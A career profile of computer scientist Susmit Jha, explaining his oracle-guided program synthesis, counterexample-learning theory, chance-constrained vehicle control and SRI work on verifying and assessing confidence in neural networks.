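# Susmit Jha's career: from program synthesis at Berkeley to SRI and DARPA

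## Doctoral work at Berkeley on synthesizing programs, 2006 to 2011

Susmit Jha is a computer scientist who combines machine learning with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving that it meets the specification. He finished a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2011, then spent almost five years in industrial research at Intel and United Technologies. In 2016 he moved to SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, where he became a technical director. He has been a program manager at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) since August 2025, according to the agency's staff page *Susmit Jha*. A program manager there designs a research program and oversees the teams it funds.

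According to his web page, Jha studied for a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur from 2002 to 2006, then started at Berkeley in August 2006. His advisor was Sanjit Seshia, who works on formal methods. The other members of his thesis committee were Claire Tomlin, a control theorist, and Dorit Hochbaum, a specialist in optimization. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Automated System Synthesis Using SCIDUCTION* (2011), Jha also thanks three researchers at SRI, where he spent two summers as a student. Ashish Tiwari was his mentor there and co-authored the work behind three of the thesis's four technical chapters. The other two researchers, John Rushby and Natarajan Shankar, wrote papers with him after he joined SRI.

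### Induction, deduction and the counterexample loop

The thesis is about program synthesis, which means automatically generating a program from a specification or from examples of its behavior. Synthesis can use both induction and deduction. Seshia (2016), in the lecture slides *Formal Inductive Synthesis*, defines induction as inferring general rules from specific examples, and deduction as applying general rules to specific instances. Machine learning is inductive, so its conclusions may be wrong, whereas deductive conclusions must be right if the rules are.

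Much of the recent progress on the deductive side came from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. An SMT solver takes a list of logical constraints over numbers, bit strings and similar data, decides whether all of them can hold at once, and, if they can, returns values that satisfy them. In 2009 Jha, Rhishikesh Limaye and Seshia published their own SMT solver, Beaver, for arithmetic on bit strings.

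One way to join the two kinds of reasoning was already in use, under the name counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A learner proposes a candidate program, a checker looks for an input on which the candidate fails, and that input goes back to the learner as a new example. Seshia's slides contain a small case, in which the wanted function returns the larger of two numbers x and y. The learner has no examples at first and proposes plain x. The checker finds a failure at x = 0, y = 1. Next comes plain y, which fails at x = 1, y = 0. The third proposal is the constant 1, which fits both examples and fails when both numbers are 0. The fourth, "if x ≤ y then y, otherwise x", passes. (Jha and Seshia later worked out a theory of when this loop converges.)

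The checker needs a complete specification of what the program should do, and Jha's thesis starts from problems where one is hard to write. Suppose a programmer wants to switch off the rightmost unbroken run of 1s in a string of bits, so that 01101100 becomes 01100000. It is easy to give the right output for a particular input, but the natural formal specification is full of nested "there exists" and "for all" conditions, which are hard for a programmer to write and hard for existing tools to check against. Malware poses a related problem. The disguised code is a complete specification of itself, and comparing a cleaned-up version with it mathematically is impractical, but running it on one input is easy.

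Jha replaced the specification with an oracle, a source that gives the correct output for any input, and made up for the lost information with an assumption about the form of the program. He and Seshia called the general approach sciduction, for "structurally constrained induction and deduction". It combines a structure hypothesis (the assumption about form), an inductive engine that learns from examples, and a deductive engine that solves the logical problems that arise. Seshia extended the approach from synthesis to verification in papers published in 2012 and 2015.

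### The oracle-guided algorithm

The thesis's best-known algorithm is joint work with Seshia, Tiwari and Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) presented it in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in Cape Town. The algorithm produces short programs without loops. Many of the test problems involve bit strings, because programs that manipulate them are used in routers, graphics and encryption code, and efficient ones are hard to invent.

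For the run of 1s, a loop that steps along the string from the right would work, slowly. Four operations on the whole string also do it, whatever its length:

| Line | Operation | Inputs come from | Value when x = 01101100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the input x | | 01101100 |
| 1 | t1 = x − 1 | line 0 | 01101011 |
| 2 | t2 = t1 OR x | lines 1 and 0 | 01101111 |
| 3 | t3 = t2 + 1 | line 2 | 01110000 |
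| 4 | y = t3 AND x | lines 3 and 0 | 01100000 |

Subtracting 1 from x flips its lowest 1 and every 0 below it. OR gives a 1 wherever either string has one, so combining the result with x restores the lost 1 and extends the run of 1s to the right-hand end. Adding 1 clears the run and carries a 1 into the place above it. AND keeps a 1 only where both strings have one, and x has a 0 just above the run, so the carried 1 disappears.

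To find this program automatically, the user first supplies a library of components, here "subtract 1", OR, "add 1" and AND, each with a formula for what it does. The program must use each component exactly once, but the user can include two copies of an operation, and a clean-up step later deletes lines that do not affect the result.

The algorithm has to find how the components are wired together. It gives each component a whole number for the line it occupies in the program, and each input a whole number for the line its value comes from. Four components with six inputs between them therefore need ten numbers. No two components can share a line, and every input must come from an earlier line than the component that uses it. Any ten numbers that obey these two rules describe a program, so an SMT solver, which finds values that satisfy constraints, can search for the program.

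1. Pick any input and get the correct output from the oracle. This is the first example.
2. Use the solver to find a wiring L that gives the correct output on every example so far. If there is none, stop and report that the library is insufficient.
3. Use the solver to find a second wiring L′ that also fits every example, together with an input α such that L(α) ≠ L′(α). If there is none, every program that still fits computes the same function as L, and the search is over.
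4. Get the correct output for α from the oracle, add the pair to the examples and return to step 2.

Suppose the first example is 00000100, with output 00000000. The four-line program fits it, and so does the shorter x AND (x − 1), which switches off only the last 1, because the run of 1s in this input is a single digit long. For the input 01101100, however, the four-line program gives 01100000 and the shorter one gives 01101000. Once the oracle has supplied 01100000 as the correct output, this example rules out the shorter program and any other candidate that gives a different output for that input.

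Jha traces a complete run on five-bit strings. It starts with 01011, whose correct output is 01000, and the solver's first candidate is (x + 1) AND (x − 1). The input 00000 rules it out. The simpler (x + 1) AND x remains a candidate for several rounds because it is correct whenever the run of 1s reaches the right-hand end, as in 01011, 00101 and 01111, but it fails on 00110. After seven of the 32 possible inputs, only the function in the table is left.

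In this loop, the solver compares candidates with each other and the oracle's answer shows which of them is wrong, whereas CEGIS checks each candidate against a specification. The loop therefore establishes that one function in the library's range fits the examples. Whether it is the wanted function depends on the structure hypothesis, which describes a restricted class of systems. According to the thesis, the result is correct provided that this class contains a correct system if any exists. For this algorithm, that means the library must contain the parts for a correct program.

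The condition matters because an insufficient library can lead the algorithm to a wrong program. If the library contains only "subtract 1" and AND, and the first input is 00000100, the only function that fits is x AND (x − 1). Step 3 finds no rival, so the search ends after one example with the wrong program. If the first input is 01101100 instead, no wiring fits, and the algorithm correctly reports that the library is insufficient. To catch wrong programs, Jha's full procedure ends with a single call to a second oracle, which takes more work to consult and validates the finished program. He reports that in his experiments contradictory examples always exposed an insufficient library, and suggests that users without a validator can treat the last surviving program as correct "for all practical purposes". That is a reasonable working rule for libraries of the size he used, but the two-component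 example shows that it is not a guarantee.

### Experiments on 25 programs

Jha implemented the method in a tool named Brahma and ran it on 25 tasks. Twenty-two were bit-manipulation problems from *Hacker's Delight*, a well-known collection of such tricks, and had solutions of two to twelve operations. The other three were pieces of deliberately obscured code. On the larger bit problems, the fastest version of the tool used its first four inputs to run through the possible values of the last two bits, which tend to matter most in such programs, and then used the solver to choose further inputs. For comparison, Jha also ran a version that picked every input at random.

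| Task | Operations | Rounds | Seconds | Seconds with random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the rightmost 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 1.48 |
| Switch off the rightmost run of 1s | 4 | 7 | 65.45 | 163.82 |
| Larger of two integers, without branching | 4 | 8 | 18.97 | 66.93 |
| Next higher number with as many 1s | 7 | 8 | 272.28 | 1,074.04 |
| Round up to a power of 2 | 12 | 9 | 185.57 | unfinished after an hour |

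The tool needed between 3 and 13 rounds for each of the 22 bit problems, and 18 of the problems took less than a minute. The small number of rounds matters most when a person has to serve as the oracle, as in these tests. Jha connects the number of rounds to the teaching dimension, a term from learning theory for the smallest number of examples a teacher needs to single out any concept in a class. The teaching dimension seems to be low for programs like these.

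A standard library of operations sufficed for nine of the 22 problems. For the other thirteen, a user had to suggest additional components, and the search space grows exponentially with the number of components. In twelve of those thirteen cases, however, the tool reported within 20 seconds that the standard library was insufficient.

Running the obscured programs gave the correct outputs, so no person had to supply them. One snippet, from the Conficker worm, had nested branches inside an endless loop. In two rounds, Brahma reduced it to two shifts and two additions that multiply a number by 45. Another, from the MyDoom worm, returned a meaningful string for only four of the roughly four billion possible inputs. Random testing timed out on it, but Brahma finished in five rounds and half a second when the solver chose every input. This is probably the chapter's clearest evidence that choosing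 inputs deliberately helps. However, the chapter compares only versions of Jha's own tool with each other, not with Sketch, the leading CEGIS system of the time, which works from a complete specification and a partly written program.

*Synthesis of loop-free programs*, a 2011 companion paper by Gulwani, Jha, Tiwari and Ramarathnam Venkatesan, starts from a logical specification. Microsoft's *program synthesis*, an overview of Gulwani's projects, groups the two papers together as work that uses SMT solvers to search for programs built from components, given either a logical specification or examples.

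### Controllers for physical systems

Elsewhere in the thesis, Jha applied the same method to other kinds of design. In one chapter, he used it to choose how many bits each variable needs when a program moves to a cheap chip that lacks hardware for floating-point numbers. In a small example that computes the area of a circle, using 16 bits for every variable required 316.20 units of hardware. With sciduction, Jha found widths of 5 to 14 bits that required 104.65 units and kept the error within 1%.

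The second half of the thesis concerns switching logic, the conditions under which a controller moves a physical system from one mode to another. In one example, a thermostat with four modes (off, heating up, on, cooling down) has to keep a room between 18 and 20 degrees Celsius. The algorithm, again joint work with Gulwani, Seshia and Tiwari, begins with the most permissive switching conditions. It then removes every state from which a simulated run would leave the safe range before the next switch becomes possible, and repeats this until nothing changes. It uses binary search to find the boundary between the states it keeps and those it removes.

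The first controller was safe but not very useful, because it switched the thermostat 21 times in 1,000 seconds. Once the room was warm, it kept the temperature within a band a tenth of a degree wide. When Jha required the thermostat to stay in both the off and the on mode for at least 300 seconds, the number of switches fell to one, and the room stayed within the permitted range. Computing that controller took 25.7 seconds. Jha acknowledges that the method relies entirely on numerical simulation to reason within each mode, which can be unsound. The controller is therefore guaranteed to be safe only if the simulator is accurate, a weaker guarantee than formal methods usually provide. But simulation lets the method handle equations too complicated to analyze in any other way.

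### Reception

The thesis work won Berkeley's Leon O. Chua Award. Each year the ICSE program committee selects the most influential paper from ten years earlier, and ICSE (2020) gave that award to Jha, Gulwani, Seshia and Tiwari for the oracle-guided paper. Sebastian Uchitel, co-chair of the award committee, highlighted its pairing of two searches, one for programs that agree with the oracle and one for inputs that distinguish those programs from one another. He listed automated program repair, controller synthesis and interpretable AI among the areas that had drawn on it. Seshia's slides, which give a co-author's view, divide solvers for syntax-guided synthesis, in which a grammar restricts the permitted programs, into three families. They cite the 2010 and 2011 papers for the family that encodes the search as an SMT problem.

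In its conference biography *Susmit Jha*, INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, credits Jha's synthesis work with having "influenced the development of the FlashFill feature". Flash Fill, part of Excel since 2013, works out from one or two typed examples how a user wants to transform a column of text, and fills in the rest. The biographies on Jha's own page and at DARPA do not include this claim.

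Gulwani, who created Flash Fill, tells its origin differently. In a November 2019 Microsoft podcast, he traced the idea to a woman who sat next to him on a flight from Frankfurt to Seattle. He says in Microsoft Research's *Four Big Bets For Better AI Research* that he then read through spreadsheet help forums and found people who wanted a script to transform a column but could not write one. According to Microsoft's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, by early 2010 he was pitching the feature to Office managers as QuickCode, and they told him it looked too much like magic. The summary of Gulwani (2021), *The story of Flash Fill and (how it shaped) me*, identifies his own 2011 paper, rather than the one with Jha, as the description of the technology. Still, Gulwani (2020), in *ICSE20 Gulwani Most Influential Paper Award Speech*, spoke about the role the paper with Jha had played in his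 eleven years of synthesis work at Microsoft.

In both systems, a handful of examples fits many programs. Jha's algorithm obtains more outputs until only one function remains, while Flash Fill uses machine learning to rank the candidates and picks the most likely one, presumably because few people want to answer questions from a spreadsheet. So the biography's claim is plausible if it means that the work influenced how Gulwani thought about learning programs from examples, which the dates allow. There is little sign that the oracle-guided algorithm itself went into Excel.

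## Industrial research at Intel and United Technologies, 2012 to 2016

Jha joined Intel in January 2012 as a research scientist in its Strategic CAD Labs in Hillsboro, Oregon. The group researched the computer-aided design (CAD) software that engineers use to design chips. In December 2014 he moved to the Berkeley office of the United Technologies Research Center, the central laboratory of a company that made jet engines, aircraft systems and elevators. He stayed until October 2016.

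### Phone screens at Intel

Little of the Intel work is public. Jha lists one paper close to the laboratory's purpose, *Automatic microarchitecture synthesis for SoCs* (2013), written with Umit Ogras and Michael Kishinevsky. An SoC, or system on a chip, combines processors and other components on one piece of silicon, and its microarchitecture is how those components work internally and connect to each other. The title suggests that Jha was extending synthesis from software to hardware, but the three presented the paper at an internal Intel conference. Intel gave him a Division Recognition Award in 2012 and another in 2014 for "Research Technology Scoping". He does not say which projects earned them.

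Jha's published work at Intel is about the brightness of phone screens. He did it with Michael Kishinevsky and Raid Ayoub of Intel, and with Matthew Schuchhardt and Gokhan Memik of Northwestern University. Phones of that time measured the surrounding light and set the screen's brightness from a fixed curve, the same for every user. *CAPED* (Schuchhardt, Jha and colleagues, 2014) replaced the curve with a model that kept learning each user's preferences and used information about the situation as well as the light. It predicted the right brightness 41.9% more accurately than existing methods. In a user study, average satisfaction was 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale, or 23.5%, which implies a rise from about 3.4 to 4.2.

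In their 2015 paper on saving power, *Optimizing Mobile Display Brightness by Leveraging Human Visual Perception*, Schuchhardt, Jha and colleagues measured how much less readable a phone becomes when its screen dims. Thirty students sat in front of a Nexus 4 under a lamp and worked through 60 combinations of room light and screen brightness. For each one, they viewed a grid of 20 letter Es turned in four directions and tapped those that pointed up or down. The readability score was their accuracy multiplied by their speed. The same students then read a news app and rated the brightness every 30 seconds, from "much too dim" to "much too bright". Separately, five people let an app log the light around their phones for 14 days.

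The students wanted a brighter screen than the phone's default in dim rooms and a darker one in bright light. Readability also leveled off as the screen got brighter, so in bright surroundings a phone could save a lot of power with little loss of readability. The team therefore designed a scheme that dims the screen most in bright light, and compared it with two simpler schemes, with each set to cut the whole phone's power use by 8%. Average readability fell by 10.7% when brightness was lowered by a fixed amount, by 4.1% when it was lowered by a fixed percentage, and by 3.1% under the new scheme.

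The team calculated these figures from the study data, since nobody carried a phone that used the new scheme. The students were mostly in their twenties, and older people need more contrast. The 8% was a target the team set. About 80% of the logged screen time was in dim light, where the students preferred a brighter screen, so a phone tuned only to their preferences would have used more power than the default.

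### Which counterexamples help a learner

Jha continued to work on theory with Seshia throughout both jobs. They studied CEGIS, a loop in which a learner proposes candidate programs and a checker returns counterexamples, which are inputs on which the latest candidate fails. The loop always ends if there are finitely many candidates and each round rules out at least one, but it may never end if there are infinitely many. In *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), Jha and Seshia asked whether choosing better counterexamples would let the loop succeed more often.

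They treated a program as a set of whole numbers, each standing for one possible behavior. The learner receives a stream of positive examples, which are members of the target set, and proposes a candidate set at each step. It succeeds if, whatever the order of the examples, it eventually settles on the target and never changes its candidate again. The checker can return three kinds of counterexample:

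- An arbitrary counterexample is any number that is in the candidate but not in the target.
- A minimal counterexample is the smallest such number.
- A history-bounded counterexample must also be smaller than some positive example the learner has already received. If there is no such number, the checker returns nothing, even when the candidate is wrong.

Minimal counterexamples seem like an obvious improvement over arbitrary ones. Suppose the target program accepts the points with whole-number coordinates in the square from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). The learner is given only the information that the shape is a rectangle, and it starts by accepting every point. If each counterexample is the wrongly accepted point nearest the center, then (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0) locate all four sides. An arbitrary counterexample could be thousands of units away.

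In the table, a learner with limited memory keeps its current candidate and a finite amount of other information, but cannot store an ever-growing list of examples. The results for unlimited memory come from the longer version, *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015), which appeared in *Acta Informatica* in 2017.

| Learner's memory | Minimal compared with arbitrary | History-bounded compared with arbitrary |
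|---|---|---|
| Limited | Succeeds on exactly the same classes of programs | Succeeds on some classes where arbitrary fails, and fails on some where arbitrary succeeds |
| Unlimited | Succeeds on exactly the same classes of programs | Strictly weaker |

Minimal counterexamples add nothing because the learner can find them itself. If the checker returns 40, the learner can propose the sets {0}, {1}, {2} and so on, skipping numbers that were not in its candidate. The first set the checker rejects contains the minimal counterexample. The search takes at most 41 extra queries and very little memory.

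History-bounded counterexamples can help a learner that has forgotten past positive examples. To apply the bound, the checker has to keep track of how large those examples were. The learner can find that limit with a few well-chosen queries, then test every number below it to recover what it lost. With arbitrary counterexamples, it can also test numbers one at a time, but it can't know when to stop. A learner with unlimited memory never needs this help, so the bound only hinders it.

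A small example shows the handicap. The target is either {0, 1, …, n} for some n, or the set of all whole numbers from 0 up. With arbitrary counterexamples, the learner first proposes the infinite set. If the target is {0, …, 5}, the checker returns a number such as 9, so the learner knows the target is finite. It then proposes every number up to the largest positive example so far, which is correct once 5 appears. Under the history-bounded rule, the checker never returns a counterexample to the infinite set, because every wrong number is larger than every positive example. Positive examples can repeat, so the learner cannot rule out the infinite set, however long it sees only numbers from 0 to 5.

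(The example in both papers leaves out the infinite set. This seems to be a slip, since without that set the learner could succeed from positive examples alone. Adding it repairs the argument in the 2014 setting, where examples can repeat.)

These results concern whether a learner ever succeeds, and the 2014 paper leaves open how many counterexamples each kind would need. In the 2015 version, Jha and Seshia proved that for finite classes, the teaching dimension, which Jha had brought up in his thesis, is a lower bound on the number of examples. They also proved that finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method. In 2016, Jha, Seshia and Xiaojin Zhu worked out the teaching dimension for octagons, shapes that program verifiers use to describe the possible values of variables. According to Seshia, it grows no faster than the square of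 the number of variables.

The longer version also puts CEGIS and the algorithm from Jha's thesis into one framework, oracle-guided inductive synthesis, which classifies methods by the questions a learner may ask. In CEGIS, the learner asks for positive examples and for counterexamples to a candidate. In the thesis algorithm, it also asks for an input on which two candidates differ. The designer of a synthesizer chooses the source of examples, which is usually given in ordinary machine learning, so the effect of different counterexamples is worth studying.

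### Vehicles with uncertain perception

At United Technologies Jha worked mainly with Vasumathi Raman. An autonomous vehicle estimates where obstacles are from noisy sensors, so no controller can guarantee outright that it will avoid them. In 2016 Jha and Raman, in *Automated Synthesis of Safe Autonomous Vehicle Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, took up the question of what a correct controller would then be. Their answer uses chance constraints, which have the form

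Pr(safety condition holds) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the risk that the designer is willing to accept.

A chance constraint can be converted into a minimum distance. Suppose the sensors estimate the gap to a wall with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is half a meter. For a 1% risk, the estimated gap has to be at least 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16 meters. For a 0.1% risk, it has to be at least 3.09 standard deviations, or 1.55 meters. Cutting the risk tenfold therefore requires about 40 centimeters more space. If the sensors were twice as noisy, both margins would double.

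Jha and Raman published the full method with Dorsa Sadigh and Seshia in a 2018 journal article, *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic*. They put these constraints inside temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time such as "always stay clear of the wall" or "eventually reach the exit". Their software turns such a requirement into an optimization problem and solves it to find the most efficient plan that meets the requirement. Some variables are whole numbers, which can represent either-or choices such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. The safety margins become second-order cone constraints, a type that standard solvers handle well.

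The method can also divide the risk unevenly to find a more efficient plan with the same total risk. Suppose the vehicle above may take a total risk of 2% while it passes through a narrow gap and then an open stretch. An equal split requires 1.16 meters of clearance in both places. Allowing 1.9% at the gap and 0.1% on the open stretch reduces the clearance needed at the gap to 1.04 meters and raises it to 1.55 meters on the open stretch, where there is plenty of room.

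The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the error estimates that go into it. If a vision system reports the wrong position for an obstacle with high confidence, the calculated margin will be too small and the method will not detect the problem. After moving to SRI, Jha turned to the reliability of neural networks themselves. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper on comparing possible vehicle paths, still cites the journal article.

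Jha, Raman and Seshia also published a lighter paper in 2016, on inventing card tricks automatically. The program searches for a sequence of moves, such as cutting the deck or flipping a card, that produces the desired arrangement whatever the audience chooses. Planning problems in AI have a similar form.

### Explaining decisions with short formulas

The last project from this period came out in 2017, when Jha was already at SRI. He wrote *On Learning Sparse Boolean Formulae For Explaining AI Decisions* with Raman, Alessandro Pinto, Tuhin Sahai and Michael Francis. A Boolean formula combines yes-or-no statements with "and", "or" and "not", and it is sparse if it depends on only a few of the available statements. For example, the explanation for a route planner's left turn might be "the right-hand road was closed and the left-hand road was not", with no mention of anything else on the map.

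Sparsity also makes a formula much easier to learn. If a planner takes in 64 yes-or-no facts, a complete table of its decisions has 2⁶⁴ rows, about 18 billion billion. If only three facts matter, eight rows are enough once those three are known. A standard way to find them is to take two situations in which the planner decides differently, change half of the differing facts in one to match the other, and run the planner again. The new decision shows which half to search next, so six runs are enough to isolate one fact that matters. This is close to the method of Jha's thesis, with the planner as the oracle. A formula learned this way describes when the planner makes a decision, but not necessarily how it reaches that decision.

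### How DARPA describes these years

In its staff profile, DARPA describes both jobs as leading research on "trustworthy and creative AI". (It also places the United Technologies center at the University of California, Berkeley, although Jha lists it as a company post in the city.) For comparison, these are the 15 papers on Jha's own list for 2012 to 2016, including the internal one:

| Subject | Papers | Example |
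|---|---|---|
| Biological models and medical devices | 5 | Controllers for insulin pumps |
| Program synthesis and related theory | 4 | *Are There Good Mistakes?* |
| Screen brightness | 2 | *CAPED* |
| Control of vehicles and other uncertain systems | 2 | Chance constraints |
| Chip design | 1 | The internal paper of 2013 |
| Wireless sensor networks | 1 | Locating sensors securely |

None of the 15 titles mentions AI. "Trustworthy" fairly describes the work on vehicles and the explanations published in 2017, and "creative" could perhaps describe the program synthesis, or at least the work on card tricks. The description fits the public work from Intel less well, though it may fit the unpublished projects there better.

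## Research at SRI on checking neural networks, 2016 to 2022

Jha joined the Computer Science Laboratory at SRI International, a nonprofit institute, as a senior staff scientist in October 2016 and became a principal computer scientist in December 2019. The laboratory has a long record in formal methods. John Rushby and Natarajan Shankar, whom Jha had thanked in his thesis, helped the laboratory develop PVS, a widely used system for writing and checking proofs.

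Engineers were by then putting neural networks into cars and aircraft, and most of Jha's work in this period concerned how to tell when they could rely on them. A network's behavior comes from a large set of learned numbers, so there is no readable code to inspect and often no specification to check it against. DARPA partly funded the work through Assured Autonomy, a program on systems that learn and control physical equipment. Jha also worked on detecting backdoored models, which behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the input, and he lists TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, among his funders.

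### Proving what a network can output

Before installing a neural network that sets a car's throttle, an engineer would want to know the highest and lowest values it can produce for any input in a given range. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2018) presented a way to compute those limits and a tool, Sherlock, to do it. Jha's co-authors Souradeep Dutta and Sriram Sankaranarayanan were at the University of Colorado, and Ashish Tiwari, his mentor during his student summers, was at SRI.

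Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation written relu(z) = max(z, 0). A very small network might compute

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), for x between −1 and 2.

The true range of y is 0 to 1. The first term ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so bounding each term separately gives −1 to 2. This range is too wide because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same x.

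Sherlock gets the exact answer by turning the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with weighted sum a and output z, it adds a variable t that is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

z ≥ a, z ≤ a + Mt, z ≥ 0, z ≤ M(1 − t).

M is a constant at least as large as any weighted sum in the network, ignoring signs. When t = 0, the first two constraints force z to equal a, so the neuron is on. When t = 1, the last two force z to be 0, so it is off. The example has two neurons and therefore four combinations:

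| relu(x) | relu(x − 1) | Possible x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 1 | x |
| on | on | 1 to 2 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| off | on | none | |

A network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, so a solver has to avoid trying most of them. It starts by letting every t be a fraction, which makes the problem easy but gives a maximum that may be too high, though never too low. In the example, with M = 2, this maximum is 1.5. The solver then fixes t for the first neuron. y is at most 1 with that neuron on and at most 0 with it off, so the maximum is 1. On larger problems, the solver can discard a whole branch once the branch's upper limit is no better than an output already found, so finding a high output early saves a lot of work.

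Sherlock searches for high outputs with a fast local search that follows the function's slope uphill. From x = 0.2, it climbs to x = 1, where y = 1. From x = −0.5, the slope is zero and the search is stuck at y = 0. Sherlock then uses the solver to look for any input whose output exceeds the current best by at least a set tolerance (0.05 in the experiments). The solver might return x = 0.3, from which the local search climbs to 1. The next call finds no input with an output of 1.05 or more, so Sherlock reports 1.05 as the upper limit. Dutta and colleagues proved that this procedure always ends, and that the reported limit is at least the true maximum and exceeds it by no more than the tolerance. The procedure resembles CEGIS in that a fast method proposes an answer and an exact one either confirms it or returns an input that refutes it.

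The team tested 16 networks with 100 to 6,845 neurons. These are some of the processor times that Dutta, Kushner and colleagues (2019), in *Sherlock*, list, with Sherlock and the plain solver each running on a single core:

| Neurons | Layers | Sherlock | Solver without local search | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.4 s | 0.3 s | 9 s |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 min 20 s | 36 s | 1 h 6 min |
| 2,292 | 14 | 8 min 11 s | 1 h 1 min | failed |
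| 3,822 | 24 | 5 h 57 min | timed out | failed |
| 6,845 | 127 | 3 min 27 s | timed out | failed |

Local search helped on all six networks with more than 1,000 neurons, but the plain solver was faster on eight of the ten smaller ones. Reluplex, an earlier verifier, had the easier task of checking a range that Sherlock had already found. It finished six of the 16 networks and stopped with an internal error on the rest, so the comparison is weak evidence about its speed on large networks.

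The number of neurons does not reliably predict how hard a network is to check. The largest network took under four minutes because the first local search happened to reach the maximum. In an earlier version of the work, *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) generated 100 random networks, each with 250 neurons and half of the possible connections. Their tool solved none within 20 minutes.

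The 2017 version also includes a proof about a network that classifies handwritten digits. The proof covers only changes to a block of 50 pixels in the top left corner of one 784-pixel image of a 5. Whatever the changes to that block, the network's score for "5" stays above 9.6 and no other digit scores more than 5.71, so the label cannot change.

Twelve of the 16 test networks came from control problems. The team joined a controller to a second network that imitated the physical system, and repeated the pair for several time steps. The output range then shows where the system could end up. As with the simulations in Jha's thesis, the result holds for the real system only if the second network imitates it accurately. Dutta, Taisa Kushner and Sankaranarayanan later applied the method to an artificial pancreas, using a network that predicts blood glucose an hour ahead to work out safe doses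 of insulin.

Verifiers are now tested on far larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool was entered in every benchmark.

Proofs of this kind are difficult partly because of size and partly because they need a precise set of inputs and a precise property. Both can be specified for a throttle, but nobody can write down the set of all camera images that show a pedestrian.

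### A confidence score for one decision

Even without such a specification, it helps to know whether to trust a network's answer for a particular image. Classifiers produce a confidence score for each answer, but the score is often high when the answer is wrong. The usual corrections need extra data or several trained networks, which a user may not have. In *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Jha, Raj and colleagues proposed a confidence score that needs only the trained network.

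Two of Susmit Jha's seven co-authors on the paper share his surname. Sumit Kumar Jha, then at the University of Central Florida, had also co-written the earlier papers on biological models and insulin pumps. The other is Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

The basic idea is to change the input a little, many times, and count how often the answer stays the same. An image has too many pixels to try every small change, and most changes make no difference. The method therefore concentrates on the pixels that contributed most to the decision:

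1. Compute an attribution Aⱼ for each feature xⱼ of the input, which measures how much that feature contributed to the answer. Existing methods do this by comparing the input with a neutral baseline, such as a black image.
2. Give each feature a probability proportional to |Aⱼ/xⱼ|.
3. Generate many altered inputs by resetting features to the baseline with those probabilities.
4. Run the network on all of them. The confidence is the share for which the answer does not change.

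The ratio in step 2 approximates how sensitive the output is to that feature. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, Aⱼ is the feature's weight times its value, so the ratio is exactly the weight. Suppose, in a simplified case, that three features have ratios of 6, 3 and 1, and each altered input resets one of them. The method picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If only resetting the first changes the answer, the confidence is 0.4. Picking features evenly would give 0.67, so the method errs on the low side by design.

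Stickers designed to fool a classifier show why this can work. In one example, a patch on a picture of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, makes the network label it a banana. The wrong label depends on a small group of pixels in the patch, and when the method masks them, the label often returns to "yawl". The same masking doesn't change the label of the original picture. According to a project poster, *Self Improving Cyber Physical System Attribution Based Confidence ABC for Deep Learning*, masking 0.4% of attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels on patched images.

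For unfamiliar inputs, the team used a network trained on handwritten digits and counted how many images scored above 0.85:

| Images | Share with confidence above 0.85 |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 70% |
| Letters | 26% |
| Clothing | 19% |

The score separates the groups imperfectly. A cut-off at 0.85 would reject 30% of the ordinary digits and still accept about a quarter of the letters and a fifth of the clothes. Other researchers had shown that small changes to an image can distort its attributions. Jha and his co-authors acknowledged that this left the score open to attack, but argued that fooling a network and its confidence score together is harder than fooling the network alone.

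A year later Jha was more skeptical of methods that estimate confidence in a network's judgments. In a paper with Rushby and Shankar, he called using them prudent, but wrote that changing a few pixels can often defeat them and that they "do not contribute greatly to assurance". Assurance here means evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in its intended setting.

### Assurance through a model of the world

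Neural networks will sometimes misread images, so *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) proposes building the rest of the system to catch the errors.

A self-driving car's perception system produces a model of the surroundings, with the positions, speeds and types of nearby objects, and the car plans its actions from that model. Ordinary software can check whether a planned action is safe given the model, and engineers already know how to assure ordinary software. The remaining task is to show that any action that is safe according to the model is also safe in the world. The model need not be exact to meet this condition. It can include a pedestrian who is not there, for example, though this may make the car slow down unnecessarily.

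Most systems build the model from the bottom up, by interpreting each new sensor reading and adding the result. Jha and his co-authors illustrate the danger with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle, unknown and a bicycle again. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path.

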